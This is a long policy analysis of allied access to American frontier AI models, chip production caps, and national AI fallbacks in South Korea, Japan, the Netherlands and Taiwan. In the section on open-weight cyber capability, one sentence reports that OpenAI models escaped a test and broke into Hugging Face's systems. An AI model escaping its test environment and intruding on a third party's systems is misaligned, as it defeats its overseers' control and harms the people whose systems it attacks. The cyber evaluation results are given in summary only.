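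The exception is hard to keep narrow because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, allied defenders need the same abilities that justify restricting a model. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help an attacker break into a power grid or help the grid's owner fix the flaws first. Allies could probably use older or open models for translation and paperwork. They would want guaranteed access most for cyber defence, where Washington would be most likely to invoke the exception.

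Congress is considering bills that would give the government more power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who tests the models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it fell short of government safety standards or seemed unacceptably dangerous |
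| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | If the government judged it dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards |

Under all three, Americans would decide. That is normal for a domestic law, but a guarantee that deferred to it would give allies access to only what an American regulator had approved for them. Existing policy is even vaguer, because the June executive order left its term "covered frontier models" undefined, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. A guarantee that excluded such models would therefore have an exception of unknown size.

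An ally could ask for a joint decision instead. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies have already worked together, publishing a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. On 41 tasks involving real flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. An allied panel could use results like these to decide whether a model had crossed an agreed line. But the United States would be unlikely to let Japan or the Netherlands veto an emergency order, so the panel might only be able to review such orders afterwards.

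The exception could also exclude dangers that already exist elsewhere, as the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does in part. Under that definition, a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon counts only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available" and could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic found that a Chinese model could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, an exception with this wording would probably not have covered the June order. However, it would give allies less protection for models well ahead of every public alternative, which are the hardest for them to replace.

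Equal treatment may be the most useful rule. The United States could still cut off a model for everyone, but could not withhold it from allied users while comparable American users had access. If American power companies could use Mythos 5 for cyber defence, so could Dutch power companies that met the same security standards. The rule would have forbidden Lutnick's decision on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations that appears to have been entirely American. Allied users would also benefit from complaints by American users, which helped to end the cutoff. Washington might evade the rule by setting standards that only American companies could meet, so the agreement would have to specify the standards too.

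Many people who worry about AI safety would be suspicious of any rule that made dangerous models harder to stop. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after a backlash over safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Equal treatment largely avoids this objection because the government could still halt a model completely.

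If a model's weights were stored in South Korea, an American company could not switch off that copy without South Korean help, as it can with a model it hosts itself. Each foreign site would also be another target for thieves, and a thief who copied the weights could train away the safeguards and keep using the model indefinitely. A guarantee could reduce this risk by limiting foreign copies to a few heavily guarded sites, or to models some months behind the newest. It would also need to require South Korea to shut down its copy whenever Washington halted the model for Americans too. The United States would then depend on South Korea to keep its word, perhaps during a crisis in which South Korea badly needed the model.

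## Would Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands accept it?

The producing countries could reject even a well-drafted American offer. None of them has had to decide yet. Washington is very unlikely to have asked any ally to limit chip production and depend on American AI, since President Trump opposes even a slowdown. The best clues to how these governments would answer are what they are buying and what their officials have said since the June cutoff.

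### South Korea

South Korea launched its national model project in June 2025, a year before the cutoff. Its models are supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government chose five teams from 15 applicants and supported them with chips, data and money to recruit researchers. It drops the weakest about every six months. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the project's total budget at about $350 million.

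Korean officials have been stricter about foreign models than about foreign chips. They disqualified the internet company Naver because its entry used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models, even though Naver had trained the main language model itself. But they supply the teams with Nvidia chips. Korean companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions design AI chips, though Kan and colleagues consider them well behind Nvidia and AMD in software and scale.

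In the August 2026 round, the best Korean model scored 47 on an index that combines many tests, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Meeting the 95 percent target would have required a score above 57. The judges then eliminated the model's developer, Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, because users and outside experts had rated it below its larger competitors.

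Motif had only 768 Nvidia B200 chips and spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments. A production cap would allow a project of that size, but the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations might not, because those chips would reach it in about 17 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

The government responded to the gap by planning to spend more. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a second programme worth 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. That is about $290,000 a chip, so the money presumably also pays for servers, buildings and power. Participating companies must match the state's investment. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after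 the tournament picks its two finalists. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which is more modest than catching up with the American ones.

South Korea's science ministry plans to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI in 2027, 84 percent more than this year and 57 percent of all government spending on AI, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026). That puts total government AI spending at about 16.5 trillion won ($12 billion), not much more than Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter.

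Korean officials give security as a main reason for wanting their own AI. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned in August that American controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The government had already said in July that it would build its own security-focused model for the public sector. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) attributes the hurry to fears of losing access to foreign models. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in June that partnerships could not replace national ability and that "having our own AI capability is extremely important," especially for cybersecurity (The Investor, *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*).

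A cap would hurt South Korea's plans to host AI more than its plans to train it. In July the country announced a $919 billion programme to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so the first phase could run about 6 million of them. If a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year were divided by economic size, South Korea, with about 1.6 percent of world GDP, would get 160,000 a year and need almost forty years to fill the first phase. The real shortfall would be larger, because newer chips do more computing per kilowatt and the same data centres could therefore hold more H100-equivalents.

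Kan and colleagues expect Korean companies to sell much of this capacity to American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The chips for that capacity might count against the American allowance, which would save some of the investment but leave the computing power under American control. The South Korean government could probably accept a loose cap that rose every year. To accept a tight one, it would have to abandon a project that President Lee Jae-myung presents as his generation's version of the broadband network Korea built in the 1990s.

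In July officials were considering paying for frontier AI partly with unexpectedly high tax revenue from the chip industry, although they told Kim and Han (2026), in *Government*, that they had decided nothing. A cap that reduced chipmakers' profits could shrink this funding as well as the supply of chips.

### Japan

Japan's programme concentrates on robots and factories. A government agency has selected a venture called Noetra to develop models that can interpret and act in the physical world. According to Brookings, 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, and Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among those taking part in the research. Noetra plans two models, one around fiscal year 2028 that handles many kinds of data and one around 2030 built for robots.

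Its computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Each is several times as powerful as an H100, so the cluster could roughly match the 100,000 H100s that an ally might realistically aim for. Japan would then have strong industrial data and its own models, but the models would run entirely on hardware that Washington can stop supplying.

This makes Japan the best fit for a guarantee based on chips. Noetra already depends on American hardware, and a reserved share with firm delivery dates would make its plans safer. A guarantee of hosted models would be much less useful, because Japanese manufacturers want to train on data from inside their own plants, and a robot on a production line cannot easily stop whenever a remote service goes down.

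The harder question for Japan would be Rapidus, which the government has heavily subsidised to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, with mass production planned for 2027. If governments based production quotas on past output, Rapidus would get almost no quota. Japan would be paying for an advanced chip factory while agreeing not to use much of it for AI, so it would probably insist on a larger one. Taiwan and South Korea would then have to accept smaller quotas.

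### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Netherlands has small national programmes. Public research institutes began building GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model, in 2023 with €13.5 million from the government. The EU, the Dutch state and the Groningen region have also agreed to fund a computing centre costing about €200 million. The EU has larger plans. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. Governments and the EU would contribute up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. The first sites should open around the middle of 2028.

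A cap need not prevent this. €30 billion would buy about 1.1 million chips at the H100 price of $31,000, if none of it went to buildings or power. The EU would receive that many in under eight months if governments divided 10 million chips a year by economic size, or in a little over two years if they divided them by present computing power. European companies would want chips too, so the wait would be longer. Still, Europe's plans are small enough to fit under such a cap, while South Korea's are not.

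Europe also wants legal control, which more chips would not provide. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the cutoff, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would make public bodies consider factors besides price when they buy cloud and AI services. American suppliers have tried to address the concern about control with "sovereign" products. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has a European board and staff and operates only in Europe. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, thinks this may be as close as allies get to true digital sovereignty.

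Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues are more sceptical in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, and Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that American law still reaches them. A guarantee from Washington would address the problem more directly by limiting the orders themselves.

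The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so its consent would matter for a cap, but the compensation might go to the EU and pay for an AI gigafactory in another member state. ASML would lose machine sales because the cap would prevent some chip factories from being built, and cheaper access to American models would not compensate its shareholders. The government would therefore have good reason to ask for a separate benefit for the Netherlands, such as a fixed number of chips for Dutch institutions.

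### Taiwan

Taiwan's model programme relies on American technology that Washington can't easily take back. In 2023 the government started TAIDE, a Taiwanese dialogue model adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama models. Officials wanted an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which write fluent Mandarin but follow Beijing's political line. Taiwan, Foxconn and Nvidia are also working on a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell chips, announced in May 2025, for researchers and companies including TSMC.

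Taiwan's ambitions for its own models are fairly small compared with its role in making chips, so a guarantee could replace much of what it would lose as a user of AI, but it would lose much more as a producer. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips protects the island from attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. A tight cap might weaken that protection by making the world less used to buying ever more chips from TSMC, or strengthen it by making each factory harder to replace. Nobody can be confident which effect would be larger, and a government facing invasion would be reluctant to take the risk.

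The form of the agreement could be an even bigger obstacle. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Beijing keeps it out of most international bodies. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China would sit on the council that set production limits, while Taiwan might not be able to sign. Any government in Taipei would find it hard to let a body that Beijing helps to run decide what TSMC makes or send inspectors there. Washington has enough influence over Taiwan to win its consent to an arrangement among allies, but the cap would not work without China.

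### Which reasons for national AI could a guarantee satisfy?

Governments want their own AI for several reasons, and a better-drafted guarantee would address only some of them. The last column of this table assumes that the United States would always keep its promise.

| Reason | Example | Could a perfectly credible guarantee meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security of supply | Ha's warning that controls could return | Yes |
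| Defence | SK Telecom supplied its A.X K1 model for military use | Partly, if the ally holds the weights and chips |
| Language and culture | TAIDE in Taiwan, GPT-NL in the Netherlands | Mostly, if the ally may adapt the model |
| Control of data and law | The EU's proposed cloud act | Only for systems that the ally runs itself |
| Industrial income | South Korea's data centres, Noetra's robots | No, though chips would help local companies |
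| Standing | South Korea's aim to be one of the top three AI powers | No |

Defence is a difficult case because allies disagree about how much independence it needs. Australia, a close ally, is willing to rely on an American company for its most sensitive data. It has chosen Amazon to run its A$2 billion top secret cloud, which should be working in 2027. An army would need more independence than this if it expected to act against American wishes, or if an American developer refused to support its uses of AI.

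The need for models that work in local languages seems easy to meet, since the best American models already write good Korean and Dutch. But a government may also care who decides how a model answers questions about its country's history or borders. It can adjust a model itself if it holds the weights, but it can only ask the owner to adjust a hosted one.

South Korea has combined several of these reasons in one programme. According to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026), it plans to give 51 million people a free chatbot in December 2026, with no usage limits and running on Korean models. An American model could serve these users better, and the 2027 budget of 250 billion won is less than $4 a person, so the service is unlikely to be lavish. But it would give Korean developers many users they might otherwise struggle to win from ChatGPT.

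International standing is the vaguest reason but probably not the weakest. Bae was pleased to report that South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, the third-highest total, although the United States produced 59. Guaranteed access to American models would not have improved South Korea's ranking.

### The case for accepting

Models age so quickly that owning one may not be worth the cost. Ito (2026), who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* that even a country prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars could lose its advantage within months. He thinks governments should ask whether they can get reliable access to the best AI wherever it appears. He wants them to use several models, test them independently and switch between them, so that withholding any one achieves little.

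Ito's argument supports access in general more than it supports dependence on one country's promise. As Leicht warned, being able to switch suppliers does not protect against a cutoff, and Ito himself says no country can assume uninterrupted access to somebody else's system.

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a think-tank proposal for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, turns this approach into a negotiating plan for Australia. Merchant complains that the Australian government takes continued access for granted. She argues that A$5 billion spent on domestic AI would buy a model that lagged behind the frontier and met no strategic need. If the United States restricted its best models, the Australian one would be too weak to replace them, and if it didn't, importing would be cheaper.

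Merchant would have Australia seek two commitments instead. One is access to the same models that Americans can use, without extra restrictions. The other is a reliable supply of computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. She proposes to secure these at three levels:

1. An agreement in which Washington exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models.
2. Agreements with the leading developers on timely releases and fair prices, for businesses as well as the government.
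3. Conditions on new American data centres, so that companies receive land, power and planning permission in return for commitments on capacity and price.

The first level has a precedent. Under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, Washington certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made defence trade without licences possible. Japan or the Netherlands could ask for a similar certificate for AI. Officials would then judge a country's safeguards once, in advance, instead of arguing about each model during an emergency.

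Her claim that a weaker national model has no strategic use goes too far, because a government that lost American access could still use one for translation and paperwork. Her argument about cost is stronger. A country that accepted dependence on American AI could spend more on using AI in hospitals and factories, where most of the benefits to its citizens would come from.

### What Britain got for its loyalty

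Britain has already tried much of Merchant's approach. It has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5. After the June order, the government spent a weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the government was told there was "zero chance".

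Washington may not have meant this as a judgement on Britain. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, the order was reportedly intended to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, and officials were reluctant to exempt individual countries. But an ally without an agreed exemption had to ask for one during the crisis, when officials were least inclined to give it.

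Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the cutoff showed why the country needed more sovereign AI capability. In July a House of Commons committee found that the government had no coherent strategy for its technology partnerships, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee's chair warned that partners could cut Britain off on a whim. Yet the government was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would get future models, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*.

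Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how much losing frontier models would harm the economy and national security. The business department was to finish it within weeks. Every ally considering a guarantee would need a similar estimate to judge how much chip production or policy freedom the guarantee is worth.

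In September the AI Security Institute was not offered Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to another Financial Times report described in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn, but the earlier exclusion still shows how little a reputation for good work can secure without a written right to access.

### The case for refusing

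An ally that accepts dependence may have less bargaining power when the terms are next negotiated. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty; it's managed dependency." Merchant would reply that Australia has no better option. The chip-producing countries do, at least for now, because the United States needs what they make.

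Merchant says a country gains leverage from something that is essential to the AI supply chain, hard to replace and scarce. ASML's machines meet these conditions far better than Australia's land or minerals. But a cap could weaken the Netherlands' leverage, since factories barred from expanding need few new machines. The Netherlands might therefore get its best terms before agreeing to a cap and find them hard to defend afterwards. South Korea would keep more of its leverage, because every new AI chip would still need Korean memory.

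Allies disagree about whether to use such leverage openly. Two days after the cutoff, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to exploit its place in the chip supply chain. Brookings advises against using chip supplies as a weapon because this would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. Merchant goes further and calls a threat to withhold supplies incoherent for a close ally, whose influence comes from being trusted.

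Dependence also exposes an ally to demands on other subjects, as Britain found when Washington suspended their technology agreement over a trade dispute. Brookings describes a more recent warning sign, a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter would bar countries from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project between Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is evidence only of what some officials were considering.

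Brookings wants allies to keep enough AI capacity and choice to stop dependence from becoming "subordination", but not to try to match the United States at every layer, which it accepts no middle power can do. Even a modest joint effort by allies might lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences or use defence ties to discourage it. An access guarantee would suit the Brookings position well if it prohibited such pressure, but would confirm its fears if it required allies to give up joint projects.

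Domestic politics would make acceptance harder still. A government that agreed to a cap would impose visible losses on chip workers, investors and regions expecting data centres, mainly in return for an American promise not to cut off AI access. Korean ministers have spent 2026 telling voters that national AI is essential to security, and forty-four Japanese organisations have put money into Noetra. If America later cut off access, even briefly, the opposition could easily attack whoever had signed.

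Voters might accept these losses if they feared advanced AI enough to want a cap for its own sake. The guarantee would then only have to offset the losses from a policy they already supported, which is much easier than persuading them to accept one they disliked. But when Korean officials argue publicly for national AI, they treat AI mainly as something their country needs more of.

### Who has come closest to saying yes?

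The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has probably gone furthest in accepting dependence in return for stated terms, through its 2025 chip deal with Washington. Chatham House describes the country's alignment with the United States as a strategic choice made from a position of strength, since it has money and energy that American companies want. But the UAE makes no AI chips, so it had no production to give up. Australia may rely on American AI just as heavily, but its agreement with Anthropic covers safety research and economic data and does not guarantee access.

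Of the four countries, Japan looks the most likely to accept, provided the guarantee delivers chips and leaves room for Rapidus. South Korea looks the least likely, because a tight cap would conflict with its models and its data centres. The Dutch answer would depend partly on what the rest of the EU received. Taiwan could hardly refuse a firm American request, but it would have strong reasons to reject any version that gave Beijing authority over its factories.

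## What could allies keep or build alongside American access?

Alongside guaranteed American access, an ally could keep enough chips and model weights at home to continue running AI models after a cutoff. It could also own part of a project that trains frontier models, with or without the United States. Either would make a broken American promise less harmful, but both need chips, which a production cap would limit.

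### A national fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski consider four kinds of national capacity affordable even for countries that will never train a frontier model.

| What a government would pay for | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic data centres running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
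| Staff and facilities to test models and run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control over data, with power to audit the systems that use it | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions |

Domestic data centres protect a country from a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and one open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations with security-critical work should regularly practise switching to the fallback. Its weights should be on domestic machines, because a government can close a foreign hosting service as easily as it closed access to Fable 5.

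Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 5 megawatts could run about 3,600 H100s, which would cost around $110 million. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and British companies are building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI.

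3,600 chips could run up to 56 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in the groups of 64 that Moonshot recommends. Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, needs less computation because it uses only 55 billion parameters at a time. If the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, they could produce about 280 billion tokens a day with Ergo. That is about 4,000 tokens a day for each of Britain's 69 million people, enough for a short conversation. If only half a million civil servants used it, each would get over 500,000 tokens a day, which is generous for office work.

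A fallback for government alone would fit under most caps. Its 3,600 chips would be about 2 percent of the 160,000 a year that South Korea would get if chips were divided by economic size. A fallback for the whole economy might need the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which would take South Korea's entire share for over seven months. If American buyers were served first, even the 3,600 chips could be hard to get. The government would also have to replace its chips every few years, so an ally with a fallback would still need a reserved share.

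### How good would the fallback be?

Open-weight models could be quite good for general work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, paired each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI used a different index earlier in the year and found an average gap of four months.

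Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score in June, when Washington ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 from foreigners. Less than six months later, anyone with enough chips could download a model of about the same general ability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also does well on some practical tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run software, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer chooses which results to publish, so an ally should run its own tests on the work its ministries do.

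The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw it is given into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models get credit for each stage, from making the program crash to running code of their choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

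The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. The testers gave each model a way in and up to 100 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route to full takeover, so these results overstate what any model could do to a well-guarded company.

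The comparison probably overstates what an ally would lose in a cutoff, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. Ordinary users of Fable 5 never had access to its full hacking ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which is alarming in general but useful to a defender who wants to test a hospital's network.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed models they matched, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The two studies use different tests, so they do not show that the gap is growing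 again. But AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Being six months behind matters less for some defensive work than for other kinds. Woodward and Rogoyski think sorting through security logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code mostly do not need a frontier model. For example, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a trailing model is much weaker at finding unknown flaws before an attacker with a better model does.

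### Who controls the supply of weights?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a fallback against American pressure partly depends on China. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models. Developers can also limit a model's abilities before releasing it, as Moonshot did with the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That may make the world safer, but it could also make the best general-purpose fallback a poor choice for cyber defence. An ally would do well to keep several models.

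Washington may restrict Chinese open-weight models too, and in July it was reportedly considering limits on access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public objections that month. An association of start-ups asked the administration to distinguish between services that a Chinese company operates and published weights that someone else runs at home. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

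Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general ban on these models by mid-October. Pressure on them came through bans on government purchases, support for American open-weight models, and measures against distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation histories in ways that could reveal how Claude reasons. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access, which Morrison Foerster summarises, also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American AI companies as clamping down on methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

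None of this would delete a model an ally had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls only work at certain chokepoints, and chips are the obvious one. Washington could make new chips conditional on an ally giving up Chinese models. An access guarantee should therefore state that the ally may run any lawfully published weights on the chips it receives. Washington might refuse to include Chinese models, in which case the ally could use Ergo instead and be about three months further behind.

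A production cap could also reduce the supply of new open-weight models. Chinese developers would have fewer chips, and most plans for a full halt to frontier AI include limits on publishing weights. Allies should therefore store the best available models before a cap begins. Licensed copies of closed models and weights held in escrow could help fill the gap.

Abecassis and colleagues add a legal reason not to rely on open-weight models alone. The models' licences can restrict use, and Meta's licence for Llama rules out most military applications. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so a defence ministry would need to read the terms before building anything on it.

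### When is a fallback enough?

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment base their October 2026 advice to middle powers on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. They combine these two variables into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access, and Adopt for Advantage.

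In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and a few companies are far ahead. Others cannot copy their systems, partly because these companies have learned to prevent distillation. American security agencies push to limit who can use the best models, and the world divides into AI haves and have-nots. The authors think some countries' best hope is then to control something the frontier companies need.

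Applied to a national fallback, the two variables give roughly these answers.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | The fallback can do nearly everything | It can do routine work, and the ally has time to improve it |
| Fast progress | It works well at first but needs new weights every few months | It keeps basic services running but cannot match attackers or competitors with the best models |

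A lag measured in months can mislead unless we also know how fast models are improving. An ally six months behind loses little if models barely change in that time, but a great deal if they change as much as they did in 2026. Progress is now fast, but the gap in general ability is fairly small, so a fallback would be adequate for a short cutoff. A long cutoff would be harder to manage, particularly if new open-weight models stopped appearing.

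A cap would probably widen the gap between American developers and those elsewhere, because the United States would keep its existing chips and others would struggle to buy enough to catch up. If compute drives progress, a cap should also slow progress at the frontier, and an old fallback would stay useful for longer. But if Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most recent gains, progress could remain fast while American companies kept the best algorithms secret. The result would be much like Chokepoint World, where allies would most need the guarantee and Washington would be most tempted to break it.

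Winter-Levy and colleagues find leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already have this leverage. The quality of today's open-weight models would be a poor reason for them to accept a cap that weakened it.

### Owning part of an American-led project

An ally that relies on a fallback runs models that someone else chose to make. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that allies help make frontier models through a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which governments and companies would train them together at a few heavily secured sites. Access to advanced chips would be one of the main incentives to join.

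The partnership's members would first agree on a pilot project and run it, then gradually increase their investment based on the results. Later they would bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership, and finally they would seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or even decades to build.

The full project would be extremely expensive. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Such a run would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No ally could pay for that alone, which is much of the reason for sharing.

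Such a project would be hard to carry out under a cap. If the cap were 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the project would need at least two years of the world's output, unless it took over data centres that American companies already own. Merging existing projects into it might bring in those data centres, but the companies would surely resist. If the cap came with the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 operations, the planned run would be 200,000 times the limit. A much smaller partnership could still work, training a few models at the scale of 2026 and giving every member a copy.

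Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by big technology companies or single states. For allies, its advantage over an access guarantee would depend on what they owned. An ally with a vote on who may use the models, a copy of the weights and some of the machines on its own soil would be much harder to cut off. An ally that only helped to pay would have no more protection than under an access guarantee, and would have spent more.

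The obvious objection is that the United States would still lead. Its government could withdraw or order the American sites to exclude foreigners, and most of the skilled staff would probably be American. Washington has been reluctant to share control of its most powerful technology before. In the 1960s it dropped its plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, although West Germany wanted one. Before committing large sums, allies could at least start with a pilot to find out how much control Washington was willing to share.

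Belfield also acknowledges that the case for the partnership depends on compute continuing to drive progress. If better algorithms could produce frontier models on modest hardware, governments would have less need to pool hundreds of billions of dollars. The smaller amounts of compute Anthropic used in 2026 suggest that this may already be happening, which also makes a project without the United States more plausible.

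### A project without the United States

In their Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers in return for rights to use the models. A few central sites would employ most of the researchers, with other computing spread among the members. Member governments would oversee the project but let its managers run it without a vote on every decision.

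The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or publish the weights. For an ally worried about cutoffs, this choice matters as much as who the members are. If the models were run centrally, Japan could be cut off by a decision in Brussels or Paris instead of Washington. Abecassis and colleagues think shared control would help, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model. Those different interests might make it just as hard for members to agree to release a model in the first place.

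The project could start with existing European computers, such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, and add the planned gigafactories later. The blueprint projects that buying the hardware for one leading cluster in 2028 would cost about $20 billion, roughly what the EU has already committed to AI computing. Salaries and experiments would add to that cost, and the blueprint warns that such projections are unreliable.

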